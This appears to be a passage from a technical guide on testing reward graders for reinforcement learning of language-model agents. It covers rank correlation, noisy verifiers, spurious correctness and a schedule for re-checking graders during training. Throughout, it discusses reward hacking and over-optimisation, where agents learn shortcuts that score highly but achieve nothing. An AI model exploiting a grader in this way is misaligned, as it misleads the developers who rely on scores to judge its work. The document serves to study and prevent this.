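The method also can't fully correct the score of a valid solution that the verifier failed. In the airline group, even if the judge ranks the cabin upgrade first among the three fails and the cancelled ticket last, the upgrade's advantage rises only from −0.58 to −0.22.

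The upgrade would get a positive advantage only if the pass rate in its group were below 15%, which in a group of eight means one pass or none. The judge would also have to recognise a good solution, which is unlikely because it is told that both rollouts produced a wrong patch and is shown the reference solution while it compares them. It is also told to ignore superficial similarity to a known patch, but it has little reason to question the verifier's verdict when its instructions present that verdict as fact.

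## What a passed test says about training, and when to repeat it

Some experiments suggest that a grader that ranks unseen pairs correctly trains a better model than one that doesn't, but in others, graders with equal or better test results trained much worse models. None of these experiments ran the whole ranking test on a language-model agent and then trained that agent. Most of the evidence comes from grid worlds, simulated robots, chat models and short coding problems, so it is indirect.

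A pass also covers only the kinds of rollout in the test, and training changes which kinds the model produces.

### Where the order predicted the result

The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient is Kendall's tau-b between a person's ranking of rollouts and the ranking that a reward function implies. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* reports a study in which 11 people with reinforcement learning experience chose reward functions for Hungry-Thirsty, a four-by-four grid where an agent looks for food and water and should spend as little time hungry as possible. Participants saw a ranking of 12 rollouts, presented as a domain expert's, and chose which of two reward functions fitted it better. The researchers had trained agents on each function with three learning algorithms and many settings, so they knew which choice led to better agents.

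Participants chose the better function 65% of the time without the coefficient, 93% when they could see each function's coefficient, and 95% when they also had a plot of the two rankings. The 41% improvement in the paper's abstract is relative; the gain is 28 to 30 percentage points. Participants could simply pick the higher coefficient, so this result suggests that the function with the higher coefficient usually trained the better agent.

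The conditions were favourable, though. The task's own measure of success determined both the "expert" ranking and which agent was better, so the ranking contained no reviewer mistakes. The researchers also chose which functions to compare and used only one small domain.

A toy example in the same paper shows that a reward function with a fairly high coefficient can still rank a dangerous option too high. The function gives a safe drive 10 points, a parked car 0 and a crash −50. Driving with a one-in-ten chance of crashing averages 4 points, so it scores higher than staying parked, although most people would rather stay parked. Five of the six pairs among these four options are in the right order, which gives a coefficient of 0.67. But if the car can't learn to drive perfectly, training will favour risky driving over staying parked.

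The paper also gives a formal reason to compare rollouts only within a task. Developers often add a bonus for progress at each step, of the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). Here s and s′ are the situations before and after the step, Φ rates how promising a situation is, and γ is the discount factor. Over an unlimited run, the discounted bonuses add up to −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting situation s₀. They can therefore reverse the order of two rollouts only if the rollouts start in different situations. A grader could fail a comparison across tasks because of a harmless bonus.

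CARD, a system by Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback*, uses an order check to decide whether a training run is worth its cost. A language model writes a reward function for a robot task, and the system trains a robot on it and stores the rollouts. After each rewrite, the system scores the stored rollouts with the new function. The function is order-preserving if

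lowest average score per step among successes > highest average score per step among failures

Averaging per step matters because episodes often end when the robot succeeds. A failure that earns 0.1 on each of 200 steps totals 20, while a success that earns 0.3 on each of 50 steps totals only 15. CARD accepts a function if successes outscore failures in enough comparisons, apparently 80%. Otherwise, it skips the training run and gives the language model feedback on what went wrong.

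Sun and colleagues tested CARD on 12 simulated manipulation tasks. On ten, its policies matched or beat policies trained on expert-written rewards. On a door-unlocking task, the first rewrite of the reward had no effect, but the second, which used feedback about the order of successes and failures, raised the success rate a lot. Removing this feedback hurt performance on the three tasks where they tested its removal.

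These results show that the check is useful within CARD, but not that passing it predicts a better policy, because the main experiments don't compare training on functions that passed with training on functions that failed. An 80% threshold would also pass a function that always undervalues one uncommon kind of success. CARD assumes the environment's success signal is correct, so it could not have found the fault in the airline verifier.

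### Where it did not

*Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations* (Mattson, Aribandi and Brown, 2024) gives a counterexample. Mattson et al. trained reward models on videos of simulated agents pushing blocks into a goal zone. They then measured how well each model ranked 400 recordings of an agent whose shape the model had not seen, and trained that agent on the model's scores.

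| Reward model | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the right order | Result of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-RLHF, from pairwise preferences | 0.80 | 85% | Good |
| XIRL, from successful videos only | 0.78 | 84% | Best |
| XIRL, from mixed videos | 0.61 | 75% | No block near the goal |
| Goal classifier | 0.61 | 76% | Poor |
| XIRL-Buckets, from mixed videos sorted by quality | 0.52 | 71% | Good |
| XTriplets, from ranked sets of three | 0.44 | 67% | Poor |

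XIRL-Buckets trained a far better policy than two models that ranked the recordings more accurately. Rank agreement still had some use, since the two models with the highest tau produced good policies and the one with the lowest produced a bad one. But a developer using tau to choose among the middle three would have picked the wrong one.

The XIRL model trained on mixed videos gave a high reward at the end of a failed recording as well as a successful one, probably because it had learned to treat final frames as success. Mattson and colleagues point out that a reward can correlate well with true quality overall and still be wrong in a small but critical set of situations, which also applies to language-model agents. Part of the result may not apply to a grader that gives one score to a finished rollout, because the simulated agent received a reward at every step and the timing of those rewards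 affected what it learned.

Similar trouble can occur with software agents. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) compared two early reward models that read an agent's transcript and estimate whether it fixed the issue. Using each model to pick the best of several attempts raised the success rate by similar amounts, 4.7% for model A and 4.5% for model B. In reinforcement learning, however, the agent improved steadily with model A, while training with model B became unstable and collapsed.

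Two other measures did separate the two models. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen successful rollout scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, and model A's was 0.095 higher than model B's. Calibration error measures how far the scores are from actual success rates, for example when only 60% of rollouts scored 0.9 succeed. Model A's calibration error was about a third of model B's. Score plots for eight tasks also showed that model B gave low scores to many successful rollouts and high scores to many failures.

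The difference in AUC doesn't establish that model A ordered rollouts better within tasks, because Shum and colleagues calculate AUC over all tasks together, and a model can raise it by recognising easy tasks. The role of calibration is also unclear. GRPO cancels any error that shifts or stretches all of a group's scores equally, so poor calibration matters there only if it affects rollouts of the same task differently. Each repository's tests determined which rollouts counted as successful, so both measures are subject to the faults OpenAI found in such tests. With only two reward models to compare, the safest conclusion is that being able to pick good winners is not enough to make a reward model good for training.

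Their later experiments gave a similar result. When the reward model chose among one coding model's attempts, the version that selected best (71.8% of issues fixed) had a lower AUC than a version that reached 71.0%, and more than twice its calibration error.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

*R-Align* offers an explanation for why two about equally accurate judges can train such different models. It compared Qwen3-14B, a general language model, with RRM-32B, a model built for judging. Their accuracy on three sets of human preferences differed by less than one percentage point. Each then scored answers in a separate training run of the same 8-billion-parameter model. The scores they gave rose steadily in both runs, but the trained model's results on outside benchmarks improved with Qwen3-14B and collapsed with RRM-32B.

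The researchers then compared the judges' written reasons with reference explanations. In the paper's example, someone says they froze during a presentation. One answer is sympathetic and happens to use bullet points, and the other is clinical. A judge that prefers the first answer because of the bullet points makes the right choice for a bad reason. *R-Align* calls this spurious correctness and measures it as a share of the correct choices.

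| Test set | Accuracy, Qwen3-14B | Accuracy, RRM-32B | Spurious, Qwen3-14B | Spurious, RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| RewardBench 2 | 87.9% | 88.5% | 20.1% | 36.7% |
| PPE-Preference | 65.2% | 65.1% | 36.9% | 62.4% |

During training, a model can add bullet points without becoming more sympathetic. The test pairs can't reveal this if sympathy and bullet points always occur together in them.

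Training a judge only to choose correctly can make the problem worse. For the 14-billion-parameter judge, this training raised accuracy on HelpSteer3 from 74.1% to 75.5% but also raised spurious correctness from 40.0% to 46.9%. The same kind of training raised an 8-billion-parameter judge's accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 82.7% to 89.2%, but a model trained with that judge averaged 57.6 on eight benchmarks, compared with 58.1 for a model trained with the untrained judge. When the judge was also rewarded for sound reasons, the model trained with it averaged 59.7.

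This may be why the paper's stricter score, which counts a correct choice only if the reason is sound, tracked the results of training so much better than plain accuracy did. But the comparison seems to cover only seven judges. With so few, accuracy's correlation of 0.37 on HelpSteer3 has a 95% interval from about −0.53 to 0.88, so accuracy could still be a strong predictor. The evidence for the stricter score is better, with a correlation of 0.95 and an interval from 0.68 to 0.99. However, Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference explanations and checked the judges' reasons against them, and two of the seven judges were trained on explanations it wrote. A shared bias toward one style of explanation could account for some of the correlation.

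Applying the idea to a ranking test takes little extra work because the reviewers already write a one-sentence reason for each verdict. If the grader is a language model, the developer can ask it for a reason too, and count how often it ranks rollouts correctly but gives an irrelevant reason. The stated reason may not be what determined the score, so it's worth checking by editing the rollout. If the grader prefers a refund agent's rollout for its "clear summary" when the reviewers preferred it for checking the customer's identity, the developer can remove the summary and have the grader score the rollout again.

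### Training results are a poor yardstick too

These counterexamples use the trained model as decisive evidence about the grader. Wang, Ou and colleagues warn in *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment* (AAAI 2026) that this confuses the quality of the reward with the success of the training run. Unstable optimisation or badly chosen settings can make a good reward look bad. A flawed reward can also look good if the agent learns to exploit it, at least when the developer measures success by the same scores.

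Luck alone can make training results differ noticeably. In the coding experiments in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026), four runs with the same error-free verifier had a standard deviation of 1.3 percentage points at the final checkpoint. If two graders are equally good and each gets one run with that much variation, their results will differ by more than 3.6 points about one time in 20. A collapse like model B's is too large to be explained by this variation, but without repeated runs, it could still come from an unlucky interaction between the reward and the training settings.

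Wang and colleagues also think that checks on separate pairs are too coarse to distinguish a very good reward from a fairly good one. Their alternative, the Policy Preference Alignment Coefficient, asks whether the reward can rank a whole series of policies:

1. Train a weak policy to imitate the rollouts that people rejected.
2. Use the preferred rollouts to estimate how valuable an expert would find each action.
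3. Move the weak policy towards the expert in small steps and save the policies along the way.
4. Sample rollouts from each policy with the same starting points, and check whether the reward puts the policies in order.

The proof that each policy improves on the last assumes that the preferred rollouts come from an optimal expert, and the experiments use grid worlds and continuous control. For a language-model agent, saved checkpoints could form a similar series of policies, although a later checkpoint isn't always better. The series would also be a weak test for exploits, because its policies become more like an expert and usually wouldn't produce the behavior that exploits a grader.

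### How much error training can absorb

Some experiments suggest that training can still work when the verifier makes many errors. Plesner and colleagues trained models on 374 short Python problems, each with three unit tests, and deliberately reversed some of the test results. They evaluated the trained models on 90 other problems, using the correct tests. For Qwen3 8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, the average score fell by less than one percentage point at error rates of 5% to 20%, by 1.4 points at 25% and by 2.0 points at 30%. It fell substantially at 40%. The 95% interval at a 20% error rate runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

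The errors in this experiment were unusually easy to absorb, however. When an error occurred, it reversed the results of every rollout in the group. Leaving aside a fixed penalty for badly formatted answers, this turns each advantage A into −A, so with error probability p the average advantage is

average A′ = (1 − p)A + p(−A) = (1 − 2p)A

At an error rate of 20%, 60% of the training signal remains and points in the right direction. Plesner and colleagues drew the errors afresh each time a problem came up, so a problem whose ranking was reversed in one round would usually be ranked correctly in another. If the grader instead reversed the same fifth of the tasks every time, the average over all tasks would be the same, but the model would keep learning the wrong behaviour on those tasks. The researchers did not test persistent errors like these, which are the kind a single-path grader makes.

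Even random errors did more damage when they affected rollouts in the same group differently. The next table shows the average score at the last checkpoint with a 10% error rate.

| What each error reverses | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 88.4% | 88.4% |
| All results for the whole group | 88.3% | 89.5% |
| One test for the whole group | 88.1% | 86.9% |
| All tests for one rollout | 86.3% | 83.5% |
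| One test for one rollout | 85.2% | 86.4% |

Several of these figures come from only one or two runs, so the order of the last two rows means little. But in both models, errors that affected single rollouts did more harm than errors that affected the whole group.

Plesner and colleagues also varied the two error rates separately. If FN is the probability of reversing a group's passes and FP the probability of reversing its failures, the group's order is kept with probability (1 − FN)(1 − FP) and reversed with probability FN × FP. Otherwise, every rollout in the group gets the same score. With FN at 20% and FP at 5%, 76% of groups keep the right order, 1% are reversed and 23% have no difference in scores. Swapping the two rates gives the same percentages, so this design can't show whether false negatives or false positives do more harm.

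The results were very different when a language model did the grading. Qwen3 8B finished at 86.9% with a 30-billion-parameter grader, close to the 88.4% it reached with the correct tests, but at only 65.2% with a 4-billion-parameter grader. Both graders accepted more than 90% of the correct work, but the smaller one accepted more wrong work. These are single runs, and each grader judged the output of the model being trained on its scores, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause of the difference.

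Studies that train models on mathematics also disagree. Plesner and colleagues cite one that found Qwen models could learn from incorrect rewards, a rebuttal that found noise did hurt, and a third that found reducing false negatives helped. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) addresses the false negatives of rule-based answer checkers. It keeps the fast checker but adds "appeals", in which a small language model rechecks rejected answers. One variant uses the appeals alone, and another also uses them to estimate the false-negative rate and adjust the training update. A successful appeal can restore credit for a solution that the checker always rejects, which an adjustment based on an average rate can't do.

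Most of the conflict disappears if the kind of error matters more than the rate. Fresh random errors partly cancel, but if the grader consistently prefers one kind of bad rollout, the model can learn to produce it. The earlier experiment with a degraded mathematics verifier, in which training suffered less than selection, fits this explanation, and so does *R-Align*. The explanation remains a hypothesis for agents, because none of these studies varied how consistent the errors were while holding everything else constant. Until someone does, a developer shouldn't conclude from the 20% figure that a 20% inversion rate is safe to ignore.

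### Score spread within a group

The gap between the scores of good and bad rollouts must also be large compared with how much the grader's scores vary when it grades the same rollout again. Suppose they vary with a standard deviation of 0.05. If good rollouts average 0.9 and bad ones 0.1, this variation almost never changes the order. If the averages are 0.52 and 0.48, the bad rollout scores higher 29% of the time. Because GRPO rescales the scores within each group, a chance reversal can affect training as much as a real difference.

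The two graders can look identical in a ranking test that averages several scores for each rollout, because averaging reduces the noise. The test should use as many scores per rollout as training will, usually one. It should also report how often every rollout in a group gets the same score. In methods that don't divide by the standard deviation, a small gap in scores produces a small update, which limits the damage from noise but also slows learning when the order is right.

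### Why a pass expires

Training makes high-scoring rollouts more common, including those that score highly by mistake. The idealised formula that Zhang and colleagues use for the trained model shows when this starts to hurt. With λ, the strength of training, in place of their 1/β, it reads

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(λ r(y))

where r is again the grader's score. Differentiating the average true quality q with respect to λ gives

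change in average quality = covariance of q and r under the current model

The covariance between score and quality is positive when better rollouts tend to score higher. More training therefore improves quality only while scores track quality among the rollouts the model currently produces. A test before training measures this at λ = 0, and the result can change as the model changes.

Suppose a task has three kinds of rollout. The grader gives failures a score of 0, sound work 0.8, and a shortcut that achieves nothing 1. The starting model produces them 59.9%, 40% and 0.1% of the time. Sound work has quality 1 and the other two have quality 0, so average quality equals the share of sound work.

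| λ | Sound work | Shortcut | Average score | Correlation of score and quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.0% | 0.1% | 0.32 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 96.7% | 0.7% | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 98.1% | 1.8% | 0.80 | −0.73 |
| 20 | 88.0% | 12.0% | 0.82 | −1.00 |
| 30 | 49.8% | 50.2% | 0.90 | −1.00 |

At the start, the correlation is almost perfect, and training on this grader is a good idea because sound work more than doubles. Once failures have nearly disappeared, the main difference left is between sound work and the shortcut, and the grader scores the shortcut higher. The average score then keeps rising while quality falls, even though the grader hasn't changed. This is known as reward over-optimisation.

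Real training follows this formula only roughly. It samples a limited number of rollouts, and it can't reinforce a shortcut that never appears among them. But a shortcut learned on one task can spread to others.

The run with the 4-billion-parameter verifier looks like a real example. The model's score on the correct tests peaked at 70.4% at step 39 and then fell to 65.2%, while the verifier's scores kept rising. Plesner and colleagues call this consistent with over-optimisation but don't claim that it is, because the verifier's scores came from the training problems and the correct-test scores came from different ones.

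A single-path grader can appear to improve during training because the model has mostly stopped attempting the alternative solution that the grader rejects. If that solution makes up 10% of rollouts, 57% of groups of eight contain at least one example of it. Once training has cut it to 1%, only 8% do, so a test on fresh rollouts finds fewer inversions. The developer should therefore keep the original pairs and track how often each type of solution appears.

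### A schedule for repeating the test

None of these studies tests a schedule for repeating the test, so the numbers below are a suggestion to adapt to the length of the run and how much time the reviewers have.

| When | What to review |
|---|---|
| Before the main run | The full ranking test, plus top-scoring rollouts from a short trial run |
| After about 20 training steps | The top-scoring rollout from each of 30 tasks |
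| Every 50 steps, or sooner if the average score has risen by five points | Another 30 top-scoring rollouts and 20 random pairs with a score gap |
| When something changes suddenly | Top-scoring rollouts from the affected tasks |
| Before anyone uses the model | The full test on fresh rollouts |

The trial run lets a developer see some of the later behaviour early. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* recommends ranking rollouts with clearly different behaviour, and gets them from agents partly trained on different reward functions. A developer can do the same by partly training agents on two versions of the grader, then discarding the models.

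The early check matters because problems can start quickly. The run with the small verifier reached its best score at step 39, whereas runs with the correct tests reached theirs at about step 209 on average. Sudden changes justify an extra check, for example when one task's pass rate jumps, rollouts get much shorter or longer, the agent stops using a tool, or scores rise while results on an independent set of tasks stay flat.

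Reviewing the highest scores finds overrated behaviour much faster than reviewing at random. In the example above, the shortcut makes up 1.8% of rollouts when λ is 10, so 30 random rollouts have a 42% chance of including it. Because the shortcut always gets the top score in its group, reviewing the top rollout from each of 30 groups of eight raises the chance to 99%. The advantage is smaller with a pass/fail grader, because a shortcut only ties with sound work and the developer has to pick at random among the passes.

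A good comparison for each of these rollouts is a top-scoring rollout of the same task that the developer saved from the starting model before training. Reviewers shouldn't know which rollout is newer. If the grader scores the newer rollout higher in all 30 pairs, but reviewers prefer it in 12, prefer the older one in 13 and call five equal, the higher scores probably don't reflect better work. A modest improvement is still possible, because reviewers chose the newer rollout in 12 of the 25 pairs where they had a preference, and the 95% interval for that share runs from 30% to 67%. With a pass/fail grader, both rollouts pass, so the comparison shows whether the quality of passing work is falling.

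Unlike the top scorers, the 20 random pairs can reveal valid work that the grader marks down and give an unbiased estimate of the inversion rate. Twenty pairs are too few for a precise estimate at any one check, but the developer can combine recent checks as long as neither the grader nor the model's behaviour has changed much.

### Continuing, repairing or dropping a task

The developer should write down the limits for each decision before the run, while there is no expensive half-trained model to argue for leniency.

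| What the check finds | What to do |
|---|---|
| Reviewers mostly prefer the newer top-scoring rollouts, and inversions stay within the limit | Continue |
| The same inversion occurs on several tasks | Pause and repair the grader |
| The fault comes from one task's wording or environment | Remove the task, continue with the rest, and return it after a repair |
| Reviewers still disagree after the task's owner has explained what they want | Drop the task |
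| Every rollout of a task gets the same score, correctly | Set the task aside and try it again later |
| A forbidden action, such as a refund without an identity check, earns a positive advantage | Stop the run at once |

Repairing the grader doesn't remove what the model has already learned. Training with the repaired grader can remove a shortcut only if some rollouts in a group do something better. If sound work has fallen to 2% of rollouts, only 15% of groups of eight contain any. In the other groups, every rollout gets the same failing score, so the model learns nothing from them. It is then usually quicker to return to a checkpoint from before the shortcut became common, which the developer can find by running the repaired grader on stored rollouts from each checkpoint.

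Dropping tasks does harm that builds up over a run. Tasks with several valid solutions cause the most disputes and the most grader faults, so developers are most likely to drop them. If all of them are dropped, the remaining tasks will have reliable graders, but the model will learn that every problem has one expected answer. A developer who counts dropped tasks by type can notice this and decide that some of them are worth building a better grader for.
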